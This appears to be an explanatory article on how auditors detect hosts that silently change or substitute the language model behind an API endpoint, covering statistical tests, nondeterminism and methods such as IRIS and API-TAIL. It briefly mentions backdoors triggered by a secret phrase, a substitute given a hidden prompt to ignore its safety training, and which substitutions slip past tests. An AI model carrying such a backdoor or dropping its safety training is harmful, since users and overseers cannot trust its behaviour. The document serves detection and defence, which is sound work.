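Three answers per prompt are so few that they often miss one of the tied tokens. When an unchanged endpoint has an even two-way tie, all three answers will be the same with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. The simplest rule in the paper flags an endpoint if any token appears in one sample but not in the other, so with one such prompt it raises a false alarm a quarter of the time. With an even three-way tie, three answers miss at least one token 78% of the time.

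Using more prompts raises the false-alarm rate if a mismatch on any one of them counts as a change. With five two-way ties, the rate would be 1 − (3/4)⁵, or 76%. More prompts help if the auditor reports a change only when several of them show one. In an unchanged model, at least four of five ties would collapse to a single answer by chance 1.6% of the time. If the model had changed as in the example at temperature 0.01, with every tie broken by 0.05, at least four would collapse 99.6% of the time. Averaging the distance over the prompts has a similar effect, and in the experiments five prompts sent ten times each worked better than one prompt sent 50 times.

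A false-alarm rate of 1.6% is still too high for a test that runs every day, because it produces about six false alarms a year on each endpoint. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured false alarms from repeated testing in systems where one language model grades another's answers. A standard test with a 5% threshold, repeated after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 67 to 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. *Who Drifted* recommends a sequential test, which limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole period, however often the auditor checks the results. A conventional detector with a properly set threshold also kept false alarms down, but it missed one of the subtler changes.

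Chauvin and colleagues instead used a persistence rule, which reports a change only if it lasts for several days. If four of five ties collapse by chance on 1.6% of days, and the days are independent, the probability of this happening on four given days in a row is about six in 100 million.

This rule delays detection, so an auditor who waits four days will miss any change that the host reverses sooner. The instructions that made Grok praise Hitler were live for 16 hours, and OpenAI withdrew its overly agreeable version of GPT-4o within four days. An hourly test could use a shorter period, such as four hours, but assuming independence is then less safe because consecutive requests may reach the same machine.

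### Eight changes in 23 days

In early 2026, Chauvin and colleagues used border inputs to monitor 53 of the 93 endpoints from the earlier search, once a day for 23 days. They counted a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four. This is a high threshold, because an even tie that collapses to one token gives a distance of exactly 0.5. The average can therefore exceed 0.5 only if some prompts now produce tokens that made up less than half of the original answers.

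Eight endpoints met the condition. One was Together AI's endpoint for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a 7-billion-weight model from Mistral. Together AI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that on January 29 the company began redirecting requests for this model to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which is twice the size.

The only change with outside confirmation was announced, and the announcement gave the date and both versions. Customers could still have missed it because their old model name kept working. Chauvin describes the new model as entirely different from the old one.

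Together AI called the redirection a same-lineage upgrade "with compatible behavior". Its policy page, *Deprecations*, allows such redirections after three days' notice if the new model is materially the same lineage with targeted improvements. For larger changes, such as a new architecture, customers must switch names themselves, because "a silent redirect would be misleading". A model with twice as many weights is hard to describe as a targeted improvement. But the border inputs don't establish whether its behaviour was compatible, because they are meant to detect changes far too small for a customer to notice. Together AI withdrew the replacement on February 25, less than four weeks after the redirection began.

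Two of the other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on January 23, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two hosts may have made the same swap. This is plausible, but Together AI's changelog is no evidence of what its competitors did. The remaining five changes are unexplained. They lasted too long to be chance, though a move to different hardware could have caused some.

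### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes the first token harder to get. Chauvin and colleagues first tried an ordinary request, then a request with reasoning switched off. If neither returned any text, they allowed the model 1 token of reasoning and kept doubling the limit, up to 2,048. If the host returned the reasoning, they used its first word.

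This only raised the share of endpoints with a border input from 76% to 78%, and it can be expensive. Some endpoints returned nothing until the model had a budget of 256 reasoning tokens, and the auditor pays for the tokens the model uses on every request.

The method fails if a host hides the model's reasoning, as Amazon Bedrock did with both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The auditor can still see the first word of the final answer, but numerical noise in the many hidden tokens before it can change that word even if the model hasn't changed. This limitation probably matters more for flagship models, because they usually reason before they answer and their hosts often hide or summarise the reasoning.

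### What to do after an alarm

As with the equality test, an alarm from either method doesn't show what the host changed or whether the change matters. Wu and colleagues also point out that text alone can't prove whether the host intended a change.

Both tests can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Few customers would notice the effects of such a small change, but small changes can still be harmful. For example, an attacker might add a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when it receives a secret phrase. A benchmark without that phrase would miss the backdoor, but the training that added it might still shift the logprobs after "x". TinyChange has no backdoored models, so it doesn't show whether the tests would detect one.

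Chauvin and colleagues therefore see logprob tracking as a first check that auditors can use to decide when to run more expensive tests. After an alarm, a customer could rerun the tasks that matter to the business, and a researcher could repeat a fingerprint or equality test.

An alarm also gives the auditor an approximate date for the change, much like the "effective-from" signal that the Korea Testing Laboratory wanted phones to send. The auditor can use that date for a before-and-after comparison only if they were already saving answers to realistic prompts, because outsiders cannot collect more answers from the old model once the host has replaced it.

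## Telling a substitution from ordinary variation

An alarm shows that an endpoint's answers have changed, but answers can change even when the host is serving the same weights. Before accusing a host of substitution, an auditor has to rule out the harmless causes.

### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Random sampling explains most of the variation that users see. Even at temperature 0, rounding can change which token comes out on top.

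Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 has no effect either. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A large language model does billions of additions for every token.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, Horace He argues that a user's answer depends on how busy the server is. A server handles requests that arrive together as one batch, and the software splits up the additions differently for large and small batches. A given machine returns the same results whenever it processes exactly the same set of requests. He therefore rejects a common explanation for the variation, that the order of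 the additions depends on which part of the graphics chip finishes first.

Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts diverged further. When the model's operations added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

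This batch-invariant computation removes the effect of load, but only for one type of chip and one version of the software. It also raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds, or 62%, in a speed test with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, another inference engine.

Different chips can give different results even for the same batch. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain that software libraries choose different methods for different chips, and the chips' matrix units round intermediate results in undocumented ways. They ran seven calculations with a standard library on three types of Nvidia chip, and none gave identical results on all three, even at 32-bit precision.

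Such tiny differences matter most when a model writes a long chain of reasoning, because one changed token can change the rest of the text. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit format, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across the 12 combinations of 9.15 points on the AIME mathematics competition and 1.04 points on a set of 500 mathematics problems. With 32-bit arithmetic, the AIME scores did not vary.

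A new inference engine can have larger effects, as Ollama's default settings showed. Engines also differ in less obvious ways, such as how they choose between tokens that tie for the highest probability. The reference software always picks the one that comes first in the vocabulary, while the LMDeploy engine picks arbitrarily. *The Silent Hyperparameter* reports that making LMDeploy follow the reference rule lowered one model's score on GPQA Diamond by 3.54 points, or seven of 198 questions.

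### The composite null

Before testing, the auditor has to decide which of these variations an honest host may introduce. The strictest standard is that the host runs exactly the auditor's configuration:

H₀: Q = P(M, c₀)

Q is the distribution of the host's answers, and P(M, c₀) is the distribution from the named model M in the reference configuration c₀. A looser standard is that the host runs the named weights in some legitimate way:

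H₀: Q = P(M, c) for at least one c in C

Here C is the auditor's list of legitimate configurations. The null hypothesis is composite because it allows many distributions instead of one. The auditor calculates a p-value for each configuration and flags the endpoint only if every p-value is at or below the threshold, say 5%. This rule keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the threshold. Gao and colleagues applied the same rule to 16-bit and 32-bit weights in their 2024 audit.

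Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, measured what happens without such a list on services that run programming agents, where the host chooses many of the settings. They served the genuine Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations, based on its developer's documentation and common practice, and ran six existing tests on it. Every test wrongly flagged the honest service in at least one configuration. Gao and colleagues' equality test rejected it every time reasoning was off, and KBF, which tolerates many settings changes, rejected one reasoning preset in 67.5% of audits.

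Collecting more answers makes false accusations more common when the test compares them only with the default configuration. As with any equality test, a larger sample makes a real but harmless difference easier to detect. Across their open-weight models, Lu and colleagues measured a false accusation rate of 23.7% for honest services when they compared one batch of tasks with the default configuration, and 37.0% when they used four batches. With the full list of configurations, the rate never exceeded 3.9%.

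A tolerance wide enough to accept every legitimate configuration can also accept altered models. Suppose a model answers "yes" 50% of the time by default and 70% with reasoning off, and a 4-bit copy answers "yes" 60% of the time. An auditor who widens the tolerance around 50% until it includes 70% will also accept the 4-bit copy. An auditor who tests the two legitimate rates separately can reject it, because about 600 "yes" answers in 1,000 would be more than six standard errors from either rate. Lu and colleagues found that three legitimate configurations were further from the default than three altered versions of the weights were, and that a tolerance wide enough for all the honest services caught none of those versions.

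The CertClaim method combines several kinds of evidence, such as how the agent works through a task and how it answers separate test prompts. It accepts the host only if a single configuration explains all the evidence. Without that rule, a substitute could pass by resembling one configuration when programming and another when answering test prompts. CertClaim kept false alarms under control in all 18 experimental settings, with an average AUC of 0.992. None of the six existing tests controlled false alarms in more than 12 settings or had an average AUC above 0.77. CertClaim was weaker at detecting models that blend the named weights with a close relative's, with an AUC of 0.877.

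The guarantee holds only if the host's configuration is on the list and doesn't change during the audit. Wu and colleagues point out that a host may switch between machines, precisions and software over time, so even an honest host can fail to meet the second condition.

### Where to draw the line

Deciding what belongs on the list is partly a matter of judgement, and researchers disagree most about precision. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes another auditing method, assumes that honest hosts use 16-bit weights and treats 8-bit weights as an attack. Lu and colleagues accept the 8-bit version published by Qwen's developer but count the developer's own 4-bit version as a substitute. The list in *API-TAIL* includes some 4-bit variants. The same unchanged endpoint could therefore pass one audit and fail another. Auditors could accept every version the developer has published, but a customer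 who expected full precision might reasonably object to getting the 4-bit one. A host can avoid the dispute by stating the precision, as Together AI does.

A host that adds a default system prompt is still serving the named model, because the prompt does not change the model's weights. However, auditors have difficulty guessing what the prompt contains. *API-TAIL*'s list includes one default system prompt, but the test still flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

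Penalties for repeated tokens are easier to list. In *API-TAIL*'s experiments, the developer of a Qwen model applied a presence penalty of about 1.5 at its own endpoint. This subtracts about 1.5 from the logit of any token that has already appeared, which at temperature 1 divides the token's odds by about 4.5. The test flagged the developer's endpoint in 27% of audits when Mei and colleagues left penalties off the list, and in 3.5% when they added them. A penalty can still harm a model's output, as Ollama's default did with step-by-step reasoning.

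Hosts have to update their software, so switching to a new inference engine is legitimate by almost any standard. But *The Silent Hyperparameter* reports that one model's vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. A regulator who relied on an earlier safety test would want to know about a change that large, even if the weights were the same.

The right null therefore depends on what the auditor will do with the result. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which a provider delivers the same model differently, from product drift, in which the provider replaces or removes the model. Either can make an earlier evaluation outdated, so a researcher deciding whether to repeat it should use the strict null. An auditor who plans to accuse a host of substitution needs the composite null, which tolerates version drift. Fang and colleagues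 treat false accusations as the main error to control because they are damaging to an honest host.

### Testing every hour

Even with a well-chosen null, an hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 438 false alarms a year (0.05 × 8,760) on an unchanged endpoint.

Many sequential tests that limit false alarms over repeated checks use e-values, which are nonnegative numbers that average at most 1 if nothing has changed. The auditor multiplies the e-values as they arrive and stops when the product reaches 1/α, the stopping rule used in *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026). If nothing has changed, the probability that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the test runs. For a 5% limit, the product has to reach 20.

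Suppose a model normally answers "yes" half the time, and the auditor suspects a substitute that does so 70% of the time. Each "yes" multiplies the running product by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each "no" multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. With the original model, these factors average exactly 1. With the substitute, the product tends to grow, reaching 20 after just under 40 answers on average.

This is quick because the substitute was answering from the start. While the original model is answering, the product usually shrinks, typically to about 1/6,000 after 100 answers. If the host swaps models then, the auditor needs about 145 more answers to bring the product up to 20.

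A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this slow recovery by resetting the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but it will eventually raise a false alarm. If the auditor sets the threshold at 8,760 and collects one answer an hour, false alarms will be at least a year apart on average, and the chart will detect the swap after about 100 answers, or roughly four days. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this trade-off between false alarms and delay as the central problem in monitoring a model over time.

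*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a form of CUSUM to monitor models that predict medical emergencies. Such a model's performance score can fall without any fault in the model, because doctors treat the patients it rates as high-risk and some of the predicted emergencies then never happen.

Sequential tests can be faster than older methods. In *Who Drifted*, a sequential test detected an artificial shift after 120 observations, while a conventional detector with a properly set threshold took 295. The sequential test raised false alarms in about 3% of the runs without any change.

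Their guarantees depend on assumptions about the data. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a valid monitor as one that limits false alarms under every process its statistical model allows, which is the sequential version of a composite null. If the real process falls outside that model, the limit no longer applies. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that one family of sequential detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs on real streams of forecasts. It recommends running the finished monitor on clean data and counting the alarms. Anyone monitoring an open-weight model can do this with their own copy.

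A persistence rule, like the four-day rule used with border inputs, is simpler but always delays detection by the full waiting period. It also can't distinguish a permanent change of chips from a permanent change of model.

### The Stability Monitor

In March 2026 Leshin and colleagues described the Stability Monitor, a system that combines several of these ideas. It sends an endpoint 800 requests drawn from a fixed set of prompts and asks for a few tokens each time. Software turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts get similar lists. The 800 vectors together form one fingerprint.

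To compare two fingerprints, the system calculates the energy distance for each prompt and adds up the results:

energy distance = 2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

X and X′ are independent answers from the first fingerprint, Y and Y′ are independent answers from the second, and ‖X − Y‖ is the distance between two vectors. The formula resembles the MMD but uses distances instead of similarities. In the earlier example, one endpoint answers A 90% of the time and the other 80%. If matching answers are 0 apart and different answers are 1 apart, the average distance is 0.26 between the endpoints, 0.18 within the first and 0.32 within the second. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 0.26 − 0.18 − 0.32 = 0.02, the same as the squared MMD.

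A permutation test turns the energy distance into a p-value. The system compares each new fingerprint with the same baseline and uses e-values to combine the p-values. When the evidence passes a threshold, it records a change and takes the latest fingerprint as the new baseline.

Leshin and colleagues tested the system on a model they ran themselves, taking a new fingerprint every hour. In separate experiments, they changed the model family, the model version, the inference engine and the precision (from 16 to 8 bits), and the system detected each change at the next fingerprint. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests. On live endpoints, where the system usually takes a fingerprint every few hours, the same change would take days to detect.

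These experiments began only a few fingerprints before each change, so they don't show how fast the system reacts after months of stability. Leshin and colleagues also report no long-run false-alarm rate. That rate matters because every comparison uses the same baseline, so an unusual one would affect them all.

In November 2025 the system monitored several hosts of Kimi K2's September version. It detected no changes on Moonshot's own endpoint, but flagged almost every fingerprint from DeepInfra as a change. DeepInfra is unlikely to have replaced the model every few hours. A host that spreads requests over different machines, or changes its batch sizes with load, could produce the same record. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that such randomness can make it hard to distinguish a change from an endpoint that is always somewhat unstable.

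Over two days that month, each host's fingerprints were also closer to one another than to any other host's. An auditor could therefore use them to tell which of several known hosts was behind an endpoint, even though they all served nominally the same model.

In December the system reported a change at Parasail, another host. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The system had correctly detected a change, but accusing Parasail of substituting the model would have been wrong.

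### Tracing a change to its cause

After an alarm, an auditor can vary the prompts and settings, or look at other endpoints, to narrow down the cause. *API-TAIL*, for example, uses 20 prompts to check whether an endpoint's answers vary more at temperature 1 than at 0. Six of the 36 endpoints it classified ignored the requested temperature. The table lists other comparisons, none of which is conclusive.

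| Observation | Likely cause | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The host counts more input tokens for the same prompt | An added system prompt or a new chat template | A new tokenizer |
| Repeated answers become less varied | A lower temperature | Stored answers, or a fine-tuned model |
| Short answers stay the same but long ones change | Lower precision | A new limit on length or reasoning |
| Several models at one host change on the same day | New chips or serving software | A new system prompt or filter for all models |
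| One model changes at several hosts on the same day | A new release from the developer | An update to an engine they all use |

Cooper and colleagues nearly mistook a change in their prompts for a difference between chips. Llama 3.2's chat template puts the current date in the system prompt. When their experiments ran past midnight, the prompts on different chips no longer matched, and up to 37.6% of the answers differed for that reason alone. They held the date constant for all the results they reported.

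With an open-weight model, an auditor can reproduce the suspected changes one at a time on a local copy and see which makes its answers resemble the host's. *The Silent Hyperparameter* traced Ollama's low GSM8K score this way. Removing the extra start-of-text token raised the score by 7.35 points, and removing the repetition penalty raised it by 11.67. These gains add up to more than the original gap of 16.6 points, so the effects of the two faults must overlap, and an auditor can't assign each a separate share of the gap.

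*AgentProv* suggests distinguishing changed inputs from changed weights by asking a model to choose between tools that do the same job. A new system prompt changes the wording of an answer but doesn't necessarily change which tool the model picks. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, though, the method wrongly flagged 20% of honest services even in their default configuration, so a changed choice of tool is weak evidence of changed weights.

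Some causes can't be distinguished using text alone. In the example of Australia's capital, "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" had logits of 2, 1 and 0. If the host halves the temperature from 1 to 0.5, the probability of "Canberra" rises from 66.5% to 86.7%. If the host instead alters the weights so that every logit doubles, to 4, 2 and 0, the probability at temperature 1 is also 86.7%. The two changes give identical distributions for every prompt, so collecting more answers can't distinguish them. Logprobs would, if the host calculates them at temperature 1. The logprob of "Canberra" would stay at −0.41 after the temperature change but rise to −0.14 after the change to the weights.

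Lu and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Suppose a test flags each legitimate configuration at most 5% of the time. If a substitute matches one of those configurations in everything the test measures, the test will also flag the substitute at most 5% of the time. To detect it more often, the auditor has to measure something else or ask the host. Parasail gave an answer, but none of the four hosts that Chauvin and colleagues asked about suspected changes would say what had happened.

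## When only some requests go to another model

A host does not have to replace a model on every request. In partial substitution, it answers some requests with a different model and sends the rest to the one it named. Cai and colleagues describe the result as a mixture:

Q = (1 − r)P + rR

Here P is the named model's distribution of answers, R is the substitute's, and r is the share of requests that go to the substitute. A host might send some requests to a substitute to save money or handle heavy traffic, and it can also do so by accident. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 had a similar effect.

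### Why averages hide a small share

Sending a small share of requests to another model barely changes a benchmark score. If sending all of them would lower accuracy from 80% to 70%, sending one in ten lowers it only to 79%. To detect that smaller drop, a tester needs about 25,600 questions in each of the two samples, instead of 290.

The equality test has the same problem. Gao and colleagues measure the squared distance between the average features of two sets of answers. If a share r of the host's answers come from the substitute, the average moves only a fraction r of the way towards the substitute's, so the squared distance is r² times what it would be under full substitution. For example, if the named model answers "yes" to a prompt 50% of the time and the substitute 70%, the squared distance between them is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. With a 10% share, the host answers "yes" 52% of the time,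 and the squared distance is 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0008, or 1% of the distance under full substitution.

The chance error in the estimated squared distance shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of answers, so detecting a signal 100 times weaker takes about 100 times as many answers. In the "yes" example, the number rises from about 90 per side to about 9,800. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, an 8-bit copy that supplied 20% of the answers left only 4% of the signal, which explains why the equality test could not detect it.

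As the share of requests sent to the substitute falls, the host's saving shrinks much more slowly than the signal. If the substitute costs a tenth as much to run, sending it 10% of requests saves 9% of the cost and produces 1% of the signal that full substitution would.

A tester needs fewer requests if the substitute sometimes gives answers that the named model almost never gives. Suppose half of the substitute's answers are ones the named model never gives. If 10% of requests go to the substitute, 5% of all answers would reveal the substitution, and 59 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% go to the substitute, the tester would need about 600 requests. Cutting the share to a tenth therefore multiplies the number of requests needed by about ten instead of 100.

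### Questions that the substitute gets wrong

Wrong answers can help reveal that some requests go to another model, if the named model rarely makes mistakes. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for 25 questions per model that the official endpoint usually answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually missed. They asked each question five times, then mixed the stored answers to simulate partial substitution.

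When Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied 10% of the answers for Claude Opus 5, their test flagged 94.1% of the simulated audits. When GPT-6 Luna's answers replaced some of GPT-6 Astra's, the test flagged none of the audits at a 10% share, 4.0% at 25% and 77.7% at 50%. Luna's knowledge evidently overlaps with much of Astra's. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the questions using the same substitute answers they later mixed into the audits.

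The researchers also tested 20 resellers, which they call relays. One relay scored 2.4 points above the official Astra in the first round and 24.8 points below it in the second, 11 to 18 days later. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and at other times answered the same question correctly. Sending part of the traffic to an older model would produce this pattern. The researchers do not claim to know which model that was, and changes to instructions or settings can also lower a relay's score.

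Fang and colleagues adapted their factual questions to this problem by putting up to ten in each request. One model answers the whole request, so a substitute's mismatches arrive together. The auditor sends each set of questions twice and compares the mismatches with those from a recent check of the reference. In replays of stored answers from eight pairs of models, the method reached 95% power once budget substitutes answered 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair. Substitutes in the same class as the named model had to answer 22% to 55% of requests.

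### Ranking each answer against a local copy

To use the rank-based uniformity test from Zhu and colleagues, the auditor must be able to run the named model but doesn't need questions with correct answers. The auditor sends each prompt to the host once and to a local copy 100 times, with the same settings, and the local copy scores all 101 answers. For each token in an answer, it finds the token's rank in the vocabulary, from most to least likely at that point. The score is the average natural logarithm of these ranks, so a higher score means a less expected answer. For example, an answer whose three tokens rank 1st, 1st and 4th scores (0 + 0 + 1.39) / 3 = 0.46.

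The auditor then finds where the host's answer falls among the local ones. If it scores higher than 73 of the 100, its position is 0.73. Ties are broken at random. If the host runs the same model in the same way, every position between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the positions for many prompts should be spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven they are:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − uᵢ]²

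Here n is the number of prompts, and u₁ to uₙ are the positions in increasing order. Four evenly spread positions (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give the lowest possible value, 0.02. If all four are 0.9, the value is 0.97.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on quantized substitutes, using 100 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They varied the share of answers from the quantized copy from 0 to 100% and averaged the test's power over all the shares. A test that missed every share below 40% and detected every share above that would score 0.6, while one that never did better than its 5% false-alarm rate would score 0.05.

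| Quantized copy | Rank test | Equality test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank test was better than the equality test at detecting 4-bit copies, though only slightly for Llama. Neither could reliably detect 8-bit copies. The rank test did much better when the substitute had a hidden system prompt telling it to ignore its safety training, with scores between 0.858 and 0.895. Both tests used 100 answers from the host, but the rank test also used 10,000 answers generated locally, which take computing time but don't add to what the host charges.

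Small shares are still hard to detect because the test measures how evenly all the positions are spread. If 10% of the answers come from a substitute, the positions of the other 90% are still evenly spread, and the signal shrinks with r² as before. Zhu and colleagues prove that the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the squared distance from an even spread.

### Estimating the share from random strings

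*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces IRIS, a method that looks for individual answers that are unusual for the named model. IRIS needs only text from the host, so it also works for closed models. It can also estimate the share of requests that went to another model.

1. The auditor asks the named model and a set of possible substitutes for random strings, such as 16 coin tosses or eight digits. Language models are bad at producing random strings, and different models have different habits.
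2. The auditor trains a classifier on features such as how often each symbol appears and how long the runs of repeated symbols are. For each new string, the classifier estimates the probability that it came from the named model.
3. The auditor sets a cut-off that few of the named model's strings fail. A string that fails is called a "tell". The auditor measures how often the named model produces tells (a) and how often each substitute does (b).
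4. From a and b, the auditor calculates how many requests are needed to detect the smallest share that matters, and fixes that number before contacting the host.
5. The auditor sends the requests and counts the tells. If there are more than the named model would plausibly produce, the auditor flags the endpoint.

If f is the share of the host's strings that are tells, the estimated share of requests that went to the substitute is

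r = (f − a) / (b − a)

Suppose the named model produces tells 5% of the time and the substitute produces them 65% of the time (b). If 18 of 80 strings from the host are tells, f is 22.5%, and the estimated share of requests going to the substitute is (22.5 − 5) / (65 − 5), or 29%. If the auditor doesn't know which model the substitute is, b is unknown, but it can't be more than 100%, so the share is probably at least (22.5 − 5) / (100 − 5), or 18%. Both figures are subject to sampling error.

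The researchers tried IRIS on 17 models available through OpenRouter, which gave 272 combinations of named model and substitute. In 54 of these, the substitute produced too few extra tells for the method to work well. Some of these pairs were close relatives, such as two Qwen3 models, and in others the named model had no distinctive habits. For the remaining 218 combinations, the researchers mixed real answers to make simulated audits of 80 requests each:

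| Share sent to the substitute | Audits flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

The estimated share was typically within about 4 percentage points of the true share. Even when the classifier had not been trained on the substitute model, IRIS flagged 78% of audits in which 30% of requests went to that model.

The false-alarm rate is low on average but high for some pairs of models. For one pair, IRIS flagged the honest endpoint 55.7% of the time. A more cautious version of the test cut the worst rate to 39%, but also reduced the power at a 30% share from 85% to 78%. Setting the number of requests in advance was also less reliable. For a target of 90% power at a 30% share, the method prescribed 112 requests on average, but the actual power averaged 73% and reached the target for only 17.8% of the pairs. This was mainly because the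 auditor had only about 33 answers per model from which to estimate a and b.

The r² problem also partly applies to IRIS. In one analysis, the number of requests needed to separate honest from mixed endpoints grew only in proportion to 1/r, from about 8 at a 40% share to 64 at 5%. But a test that relies on very rare answers needs a good estimate of how rare they are. Even with 3,000 reference answers, an auditor can guarantee a 5% false-alarm limit for at most 50 requests. The test behind the table uses a more common kind of telltale sign, and the number of requests it needs grows roughly with 1/r² when the share is small.

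### API-TAIL

Small shares are even harder to detect because a host's ordinary choices of temperature, penalties and system prompt can change the answers more than sending 10% of requests to another model does. *API-TAIL*, published in October 2026 by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, is based on the observation that these settings tend to make a whole batch of answers somewhat more or less surprising, while a substitute model adds a few very surprising answers.

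Like the rank test, it requires a local copy of the named model. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts to the host, once each, and the local copy calculates how probable each token in the answers was. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. If the named model wrote the answer, the surprisal at position t would average Hₜ, with a variance of σₜ². The score for a whole answer is

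z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

where sₜ is the actual surprisal at position t. In the example of Australia's capital, the surprisals of "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" at temperature 1 are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41. Weighted by probability, their average is 0.83 and their standard deviation 0.65, so "Melbourne" scores about 2.4. An answer that chose the least likely token at three such positions in a row would score about 4.2.

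The auditor next estimates the host's temperature setting, because if the host used a temperature above 1 and the auditor assumed 1, many honest answers would score too high. The auditor tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the scores of all 200 answers add up to nearly zero. At a fitted temperature of 1.5, "Melbourne" would score only 1.9. A small share of substitute answers barely affects the fit. In one experiment with short answers, replacing 10% of them raised the average fitted temperature from 0.498 to 0.567.

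Finally, the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. If scores followed a normal distribution, an honest batch of 200 would contain 0.27 such answers on average, but real scores don't follow one closely enough to rely on that figure. The auditor therefore generates honest answers locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, simulates many audits of each, and finds the smallest count that an honest batch exceeds at most 5% of the time. The auditor uses the highest of these counts as the threshold, so the test has a composite null hypothesis that covers all the configurations. In the main experiments, the threshold was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

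### How API-TAIL performed

The researchers tested 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma 4 31B. They used answers of up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature, and answers of up to 400 tokens with each host's default settings. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%, which was within the researchers' limit of 10%.

The researchers based the "honest" label on what hosts disclosed and on whether the endpoint obeyed the temperature setting. Nobody inspected the hosts' machines, so if a host was secretly replacing a few answers and the test missed it, the researchers would have counted the result as a correct pass.

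To measure power, the researchers took real answers from substitute models and mixed them with answers from their own copy of the named model. These are the detection rates for a 10% share and 200 requests:

| Named model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, third-party host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
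| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 settings. IRIS reached only 30% at the same share, but it used 80 requests, worked without the model's weights and was tested on different models. An audit cost less than $0.16 in host fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip.

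All three weak results involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the named model. Sending 400 requests instead of 200 raised the two rates for short answers to 62% and 71%. But for long answers from the developer's own platform, the detection rate never rose above 7%, even with 400 requests and a 25% share. The test counts only answers that the named model would be unlikely to give, so sending more requests won't help if the substitute's answers are also typical of the named model. The same release was much easier to detect at the third-party host, so the settings used to serve a substitute also affect detection.

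A host would probably save little money by running an older model of the same size, so this failure matters less to a customer worried about cheap substitutes than to a researcher who needs a particular release. A host that has upgraded only some of its machines could still produce this mixture.

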